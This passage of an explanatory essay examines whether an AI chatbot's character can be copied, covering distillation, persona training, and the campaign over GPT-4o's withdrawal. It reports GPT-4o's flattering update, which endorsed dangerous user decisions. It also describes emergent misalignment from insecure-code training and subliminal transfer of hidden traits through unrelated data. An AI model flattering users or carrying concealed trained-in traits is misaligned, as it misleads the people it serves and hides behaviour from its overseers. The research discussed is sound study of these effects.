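Character training clearly gave a more durable result than the alternatives. The coherence figures deserve some caution because GLM 4.5 Air was both teacher and judge, and its judgments may have been biased toward replies that resembled its own.

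Fine-tuning mostly preserved the models' abilities. Maiya and colleagues tested the flourishing, loving and misaligned personas on five benchmarks and report no general loss except with the misaligned persona, whose constitution calls for misleading advice. Their summary is slightly too favorable, because with the loving persona, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4%. However, its score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose from 59.5% to 70.0%. Llama's TruthfulQA score hardly changed, and Gemma's rose by nearly 3 points.

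The most encouraging result for copying is that training made the three host models more alike. Each model's choices about which traits to express were used to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. But this compares the hosts with one another, not with GLM 4.5 Air, and two models can rank traits similarly while expressing them on different occasions.

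To copy an existing character, a developer would replace GLM's replies in step 2 with the target's. Step 3 would then become a problem, because the host invents details about itself. For example, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Such details may make a new character more consistent, but in a copy they could include things the target would never say.

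### Training on another model's replies

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In 2023 many developers distilled ChatGPT into smaller open models and thought they had nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that these models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style.

They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of public conversations with ChatGPT. To measure style, they compared each trained model's reply to a request with ChatGPT's reply. They also compared two ChatGPT replies to the same request, which gives a rough upper limit on how closely a model could match its style.

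| Measure of similarity to ChatGPT's first reply | LLaMA before | LLaMA after | ChatGPT's second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

By these measures, the student's replies resembled ChatGPT's almost as closely as ChatGPT's replies resembled each other. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student's replies as good as ChatGPT's or better. But after training, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA answered only 15% of a set of factual questions correctly, down from 20% before. ChatGPT answered 31% correctly. In one example, the student explained a machine learning technique with the same overview, list and closing summary as ChatGPT, but its explanation was completely wrong.

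The student's score rose to 27% when Gudibande and colleagues trained it on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions resembling the test. Imitation could therefore improve a narrow ability when the examples covered it. Students trained on general conversations also picked up some of ChatGPT's conduct. They produced less toxic text, apparently because they had learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did.

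Gudibande and colleagues concluded that someone with an equally capable base model could easily copy another model's persona and behaviour. Their experiments make that plausible but don't test it, because every student was weaker than ChatGPT and the measures of style covered little more than layout, length and vocabulary. Those measures don't show whether a student would disagree with a user in the same cases as its teacher.

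Someone replacing an old model with a newer one usually has the opposite problem from the developers of 2023, since the host may know more than the target. Fine-tuning then doesn't have to supply missing knowledge, but it may still have to train the host to make the target's mistakes, if a faithful copy includes them.

More recent experiments, such as those by Maiya and colleagues, suggest that a model can take on a new manner without losing much ability, but success depends heavily on the training examples. Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on social media posts and dialogues labelled by personality. The trained models were no better at playing different personalities than the original models were with a prompt. Krabbe and Shi recommend better data that more closely matches the situations where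 the model will be used.

AI companies may well consider character easy to copy. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's personality in February 2025 and said little about how. Interconnects' *Character training* suggests one possible reason, that a detailed account would help competitors distil the personality, but offers no evidence that this was OpenAI's reason.

### Matching the mix of replies but not the occasions

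A student model can show the right variety of behaviour overall and still behave wrongly in individual cases. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) found this in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, when they trained models to give advice as people do.

They sorted advice into five personas. The Healer comforts people and the Stoic challenges them, and both help them face the situation and decide for themselves. Their bad counterparts are the Enabler, whose comfort encourages people to avoid the problem, and the Doomer, whose criticism offers no way forward. The Technician gives neutral, practical instructions.

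On 1,280 personal problems from Reddit, 46.2% of the human replies were Healer replies. For GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the figure was between 91.3% and 99.8%. Kumar and colleagues call this narrowing persona collapse. They measure variety by the effective number of personas:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of replies that belong to persona i. If a model uses all five personas equally, N is 5. If it replies as a Healer 90% of the time and as a Stoic otherwise, N is 1.38. People scored 3.87 on these problems, and the three models scored between 1.01 and 1.45. Another language model assigned the persona labels. Using a different one changed the size of the gap, but people still scored higher.

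The researchers then tried to restore the variety in a smaller open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. On a larger set of problems, its N was 2.33 before training, compared with 4.08 for people. Three versions trained to imitate human replies scored between 4.08 and 4.40, so the imitation looked nearly perfect when judged by variety alone.

The fine-tuned versions still chose the wrong persona much of the time. Their agreement with the human adviser, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.08 to only about 0.21. When the adviser chose the Stoic, the versions chose the Doomer 57% to 68% of the time. When the adviser chose the Healer, they chose the Enabler 27% to 31% of the time, up from 12.5% before training. The models had learned to challenge people more often, but not to do it constructively. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each version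 above the original Olmo only about a quarter of the time.

The original Olmo failed even though it could recognise the situation. A simple classifier using its activations from before it replied could identify 75% of the cases that called for a Stoic, but Olmo gave a Stoic reply in only 5% of those cases. Steering didn't solve the problem. Steering against sycophancy raised the rate of constructive challenge where it was appropriate from 16% to only 20%. Steering with a vector made for constructive challenge raised it to 39%, but also raised unnecessary challenge from 1% to 5%.

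Kumar and colleagues got better results by training Olmo on advice it wrote itself. Olmo wrote several candidates for each problem, some with guidance drawn from the human reply, and the researchers trained it on the one whose approach was closest to the person's. They then rewarded it for quality. The resulting model challenged people about as often as the imitations when that was appropriate, and about half as often when it wasn't. In a second study, raters expected it to be more helpful in the long run than the original in 56% of comparisons, though they also thought it slightly more likely to do harm.

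This approach also preserved the model's abilities. Training it to imitate human replies directly lowered its accuracy on arithmetic problems by 18 percentage points and its instruction-following score by 23, while training on model-written replies changed either by at most 3.

A developer copying a chatbot could use the same approach, with the target's replies in place of the human ones. Rewarding quality could make the copy less faithful, because it would also train away any bad advice the target gave. Copying one chatbot may be easier than copying Reddit, because its replies come from one source rather than from many people with different characters.

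### Traits that arrive together

Fine-tuning often changes more than the examples were meant to teach. In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models became malicious in other ways too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Harmless examples can have broad effects too. According to *Story Imprinting*, training on archaic names for birds made models adopt a nineteenth-century persona.

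Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far such changes spread. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, then tested them on others, such as home repairs. Across many training runs, the two rates of unsafe advice followed a simple pattern:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

p_in is the rate on the training subject and p_out is the rate on another subject. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. Suppose training raises unsafe medical advice from 50% to 84%, and unsafe advice on home repairs starts at 10%. The home-repair rate would rise to about 26% with a slope of 0.63, or about 18% with a slope of 0.37.

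One of those slopes comes from training only the first three layers of a model, and the other from training only the last three. Training the last three taught the model to give unsafe medical advice with less spread to other subjects. Common adjustments, such as training for less time, mostly just weakened the behaviour in all subjects.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that sycophancy learned from legal questions appeared about as often in answers about finance, security and sport, whichever layers they trained. If the target flattered people about their poems but not about their medical decisions, examples from poetry alone could produce a copy that flattered them about both. The developer would also need examples in which the target did not flatter people.

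Training a model on one trait can also give it similar traits. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, researchers trained the model Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which a helper's body language suggested that they liked or disliked spreadsheets. The helpers gave good advice either way and never mentioned their feelings. Given a choice between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task, the model chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after training on stories where the helper liked spreadsheets, and 16% after stories where the helper disliked them. It also chose logic puzzles over requests for comforting books and films 61% of the time after the "like" stories and 32% after the "dislike" stories, though neither kind of task appeared in the stories.

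Whether a model adopts a habit also depends on which character shows it. In some stories, a helpful character started talking about bees when told not to do something, while a dismissive character talked about crows. In ordinary chat, the trained model adopted the helpful character's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%. When a prompt made the model dismissive, it favoured the dismissive character's habit instead. The model had learned both habits and tied each to a type of character.

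Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found a related pattern in 120 fine-tuned models. They trained each model to adopt a behaviour, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. The goblin example came from OpenAI's experience with the Nerdy style. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts. The more the training prompt changed the model from its default character, the more the habit tended to stay limited to that prompt. The average correlation between the two was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B.

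This makes it hard to copy one trait on its own. Training a host on a warm target's replies may also give it the target's habit of agreeing, much as Ibrahim and colleagues found with replies written only to be warm. Turning the result into a slider wouldn't separate the warmth from the agreeing. *Personality Vector* (2025) describes subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones and adding a multiple of the difference to another model, for example to make an imitation of Beethoven more extraverted. The multiple scales everything the training changed, including any unwanted habit.

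Bundling could help someone who wants the whole character, because the examples don't have to show every trait. A few thousand replies from a patient, dry-witted target might also make the host tactful in situations the examples never covered. But these extra traits would come from the host's existing associations between traits, which may not match the target's. If the target enjoyed spreadsheets but disliked puzzles, the copy would probably have the wrong attitude to puzzles. To find such errors, a developer would have to compare the copy with the target in kinds of conversation missing from the training data, which requires either access to the target or a set of its replies kept out of training.

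### Traits passed on through unrelated text

A student model trained on a teacher model's output sometimes picks up a trait that a reader couldn't find in the examples. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, train a student on the rest without showing it the instruction, and ask for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student answers "cat" far more often than it did before training.

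*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that in the original experiments, the student acquired the trait only if it and the teacher had the same base model. A likely explanation is that instructing a model to love cats changes its activations much as a steering vector would, and this change slightly alters the numbers it writes. A student with the same internal arrangement can learn to reproduce those numbers by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which also makes it fonder of cats. In another model, the same small changes in the numbers may correspond to something else. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this account with the finding that steering vectors helped models predict trait-influenced text much more reliably when the vector and the text came from the same model.

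Later work weakens the rule about base models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences passed between small models with different random starting weights, including models of different sizes. Some preferences also passed between model families that divide text into tokens in compatible ways. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes positive feelings about subjects such as New York City and Ronald Reagan passing between families, but only under some conditions and through normal-looking text rather than numbers.

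The effect can also depend on the training method and the system prompt. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adding a small correction to the weights instead of changing them all. When they changed all the weights, the effect disappeared. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when they removed that prompt, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. A user who wrote their own instructions could therefore lose a trait that had seemed well established.

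When copying a chatbot into a host from another family, it is safest to assume that the host will learn only what the replies show. Thousands of the target's answers about spreadsheets probably won't teach it how the target comforted people. A company that still has the target's base model might get more from the same replies, but most of these experiments passed on only one simple preference, such as a favourite animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often became fonder of similar animals, cities or colours as well, sometimes more than of the teacher's favourite.

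Subliminal learning doesn't rule out a host from another family copying the character visible in a target's replies. LLaMA learned ChatGPT's layout and some of its caution from ordinary conversations, and the three student models in Maiya and colleagues' study learned their personas from a teacher model outside their own families.

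## Did settings and imitations bring back GPT-4o?

GPT-4o is the best-known case of users wanting a withdrawn model's character back. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Its behaviour changed several times during that period, so anyone who wants to copy it has to decide which version they mean.

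### From the flattering update to the withdrawal

In late April 2025, an update made GPT-4o praise almost anything users said and go along with plainly dangerous decisions. OpenAI reversed it within days, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Some users still missed the flattering version months later.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying customers could keep the old model, according to Fortune (2026). On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that even when a user had chosen GPT-4o, the system might switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model if the conversation became sensitive or emotional. People who compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 on such subjects that autumn may therefore sometimes have been reading GPT-5's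 replies in both cases.

By the end of 2025, ChatGPT had its new base styles and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced it would withdraw GPT-4o because these improvements were "now in place" and only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Campaigners disputed what the 0.1% figure meant. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all, and paying users had to switch back to it manually. The figure also doesn't measure how closely the new settings matched GPT-4o.

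OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could still use it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Posts under the hashtag #keep4o peaked around the withdrawal, about two months after OpenAI added the warmth control, so the settings evidently hadn't satisfied the campaigners. Users who changed a setting and were content had no reason to post, so the posts don't show how many of them there were.

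The campaign to keep GPT-4o continued after OpenAI retired the model. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco office on 28 February, with hundreds of paper cranes. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. By 11 October, a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures, and 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners' demands.

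People have also mourned models other than GPT-4o. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users called the news painful and the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

### What users said they had lost

The first protests came before the trait controls existed. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts under the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% expressed reliance on it as a tool, which Lai calls instrumental dependency.

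The second figure overstates how many people were talking about work. Most of it comes from a code for posts in which the model made users feel valued or understood, and only 55 posts (3.7%) were coded for productivity. Still, some losses were practical. One user described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and said its sudden removal hurt that business. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* also describes users whose main complaint was a broken workflow.

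Other users believed their companion could not exist without GPT-4o. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." ChatGPT and the companion's name remained, but a different model was answering. Lai suggests this belief explains why few people talked about moving their companion elsewhere. By contrast, when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services.

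Many posts were about having no say in the change. Of the 31 posts that described the change in words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that didn't mention a loss of choice so explicitly. The sample is small, and ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts.

Wu had far more material, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller related model, to sort the posts into categories. It labeled 22,879 posts as giving an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, with at most two reasons recorded per post. The table's last column is an inference from the category definitions, because Wu didn't ask users what would satisfy them.

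| Reason | Share of posts with a reason | What might restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and continuity | 36.7% | A faithful copy, if the user accepts it as the same companion |
| Style and quality of replies | 30.6% | A faithful copy |
| Users' rights | 29.2% | A choice of models, or a say in the decision |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% | A good enough substitute |
| Wider social and ethical concerns | 25.2% | Different company policy |
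| Personalised support and shared history | 11.4% | A suitable model with the user's old records |

Wu has no separate category for warmth and counts empathy as part of style and emotional support as part of trust, so the table can't show how many people wanted what the warmth setting adjusts. Only 10.7% of the posts that mentioned style gave no other reason, and 42% also mentioned trust and continuity. Users' rights was the only reason given in 34% of the posts that mentioned it, and even a perfect copy wouldn't resolve that objection if OpenAI could withdraw the copy in the same way.

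The percentages are approximate. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on 200 posts. One human coder's agreement with the majority of five models was moderate to good, depending on the category. Both studies also record what people chose to say in public during a campaign, and someone who just missed the emojis might well have written about rights because that is a better argument to put to a company.

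Users' working habits and shared history with an old model also make a new one feel unfamiliar, whatever its character. A writer who has spent a year learning which requests get good ideas from GPT-4o has to learn this again with any other model. This unfamiliarity might fade with practice, but a difference in judgement would remain. Neither study followed individual users long enough to tell the two apart.

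### Did the newer models have less empathy?

Many campaigners said that the newer models were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tried to measure this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. They ran each script, which had ten user messages, five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, producing 2,100 replies. A language model then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures, taking the earlier conversation into account.

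The table gives the average scores on four of these measures. The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the three models were really alike.

| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |
| Boundaries between user and AI | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |

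Keeman and Keeman conclude that users were wrong about what had changed. In their view, the newer models were as empathetic as GPT-4o, but they were better at detecting danger and more likely to give advice that should come from a professional.

The empathy result can't support that much, because all three models received a system prompt instructing them to "be warm, helpful, and honest" about their limitations. The models were therefore told to show the warmth that users said was missing by default, although Keeman and Keeman call the prompt minimal and say it let them measure default behaviour. If GPT-5-mini were cold without the instruction and warm with it, this experiment would give the same result.

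Sample size is a smaller problem than the high scores. Assuming the 70 conversations per model are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in empathy between GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o runs from about −0.13 to 0.33 points. That rules out a large advantage for GPT-4o on this scale. But every model averaged nearly 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for one to stand out. A reply that names the user's feelings and takes them seriously may score 9 whether its tone is warm and familiar or impersonal.

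The models tested were also an imperfect match for the ones users were comparing. Users were complaining about GPT-5 and later GPT-5.2, not the smaller GPT-5-mini. And o4-mini wasn't really a successor to GPT-4o, since OpenAI withdrew both from ChatGPT on the same day. The researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets developers use models in their own programs, and that version may not have been the one ChatGPT's users missed.

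The scores come from EmpathyC, a commercial product from a company the first author founded. Keeman and Keeman disclose this, describe their scoring criteria, and share the scripts. But no human raters checked the scores, and nobody who had used GPT-4o for months took part.

The researchers suggest that users felt a difference the scores didn't show because GPT-4o was less consistent and people remember its best moments. Their figures support this only weakly. The standard deviation of the empathy scores was 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5-mini, but it was highest, at 0.81, for o4-mini, which inspired no comparable movement. They reply that o4-mini was mainly a developers' model, so few people saw its best moments. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't test it.

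The differences at particular moments are more informative than the averages. In a script where a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, and it failed to recognise the crisis at that stage in two of its five runs. GPT-5-mini never averaged below 7.8. In another script, where a lonely retiree gradually comes to depend on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at 9.87. GPT-4o did better with panic attacks, scoring 9.68 for advice safety compared with GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

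With five runs of each script, these figures are rough, and the most striking scripts will look more striking than they would on a repeat. But the overall differences in crisis detection and advice safety don't depend on any one script. Models that receive the same instruction to be warm can therefore score alike on empathy and still behave differently when a user is in danger. Someone who adjusted GPT-5-mini until its empathy matched GPT-4o's would have nothing left to adjust, and the copy would still respond differently to the 17-year-old. (In that case the difference is a good reason not to want a faithful copy.)

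### Unofficial copies

Enthusiasts have offered their own versions of GPT-4o, along with "training kits" meant to give other chatbots its manner. A website that sends messages to GPT-4o through the API provides replies from the real model, not an imitation. A kit made of instructions and sample conversations is a persona prompt for a different model. A third approach is to fine-tune another model on saved GPT-4o replies.

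Even the real GPT-4o in the API differs somewhat from the model people lost. Until 17 February 2026, developers could use "chatgpt-4o-latest", which followed the version in ChatGPT. Wu points out that OpenAI never published a fixed version of the later GPT-4o. The newest fixed version dates from 20 November 2024, before the March 2025 update whose weights the coalition wants. A website's claim to offer "the original 4o" may therefore be true, but the model may still disappoint someone who became attached to GPT-4o in the summer of 2025.

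This access is also about to end. The fixed version from May 2024 was due to close on 23 October 2026. OpenAI will shut down the remaining two standard GPT-4o versions, and any fine-tuned versions of them, on 14 January 2027. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after that date, but this is hardly an option for someone who wants a companion back.

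None of the three studies tested an unofficial copy, so the evidence for these copies is mostly users' testimony. That testimony deserves some weight because long-term users knew the model well. But users know they are talking to a copy, and many badly want it to work. They may also have given it their old companion's name and a summary of their life together. A reply that mentions last year's holiday can feel like the old model's even if any chatbot with the same notes would have mentioned it.

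A good kit could still help, at least on subjects the user had already discussed with GPT-4o. Saved conversations might help a host model imitate GPT-4o, as questioning a real Opus helped Gemini impersonate Opus.

### Could OpenAI train GPT-4o again?

The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated* summarises an argument by Roon, an OpenAI employee known by that name on X, that a model's personality can't be repeated. Training involves chance, especially in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out replies and learns from the rewards they receive. In two runs on the same data, the model will try different replies, learn slightly different lessons and end up with a somewhat different personality. The developers can't choose to get the earlier one again.

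In a November 2025 post that he later deleted, Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and said he hoped it would die soon. His dislike doesn't make the argument wrong, and he works at the company that trained the model. But The Decoder's short report contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how much personality varies between runs or whether a user would notice.

The argument is plausible, but it concerns repeating a training run, which is a different task from imitating the result. If someone shuffles a pack of cards, shuffling a second pack in the same way will almost certainly give a different order. But anyone who can see the first pack can arrange the second to match it. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's replies would be more like arranging the second pack to match.

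The comparison makes imitation look a little better than it is, because nobody can see the whole pack. Chance would still affect the host's behaviour in situations that the saved replies don't cover, so two copies trained on the same replies might treat an unfamiliar request differently. Roon's argument is strongest here. A developer could investigate how much this matters by training several copies on the same examples and comparing how they handle requests that the examples don't cover.

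Chance in training doesn't matter if the original weights still exist, because running them again with the same instructions and memories would produce the same distribution of replies. For this reason, campaigners now ask for the weights. According to 量子位, Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for as long as the company exists. It also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. OpenAI has made no such promise about GPT-4o, despite the coalition's request.

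### The test nobody ran

OpenAI was in the best position to find out whether its settings could replace GPT-4o. Before February 2026, it had the model, its successors and many people who knew GPT-4o very well. A proper test would have asked those people to talk to a model without knowing which one it was. It could have been GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 with its default settings, GPT-5.2 with the Friendly style and more warmth, or GPT-5.2 with a detailed description and samples of GPT-4o's replies. The test could also have included a fine-tuned copy.

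The real GPT-4o has to be among the partners, because a disappointed user might reject nearly everyone, as GPT-5.4 did in the imitation games.

Every partner would also need the same saved memories and earlier conversations. Otherwise users could recognise GPT-4o because it remembered their dog's name. But those conversations contain GPT-4o's replies, which the host can imitate. The researchers could measure how much this helps the host by repeating the test without the history. They could also compare GPT-4o without the memories to GPT-5.2 with them. If users felt more comfortable with GPT-5.2, much of what they missed was probably the history and not the model's character.

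The conversations should last for weeks and include the user's ordinary work as well as moments when they are upset or mistaken. Users would say which partner they thought was GPT-4o and, separately, which they preferred, because someone might prefer a copy that is easy to tell from the original. With 200 independent judgements, an observed success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which would rule out easy recognition but not a slight difference. Several judgements from the same person wouldn't be fully independent, so the test would need many people.

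Researchers outside OpenAI can still run a weaker version with the two remaining API versions until 14 January 2027. After that, unless they have arranged dedicated access or OpenAI restores the model, they will have to rely on saved replies. People could rate those against a copy's replies to the same messages, but they couldn't ask GPT-4o a new question.
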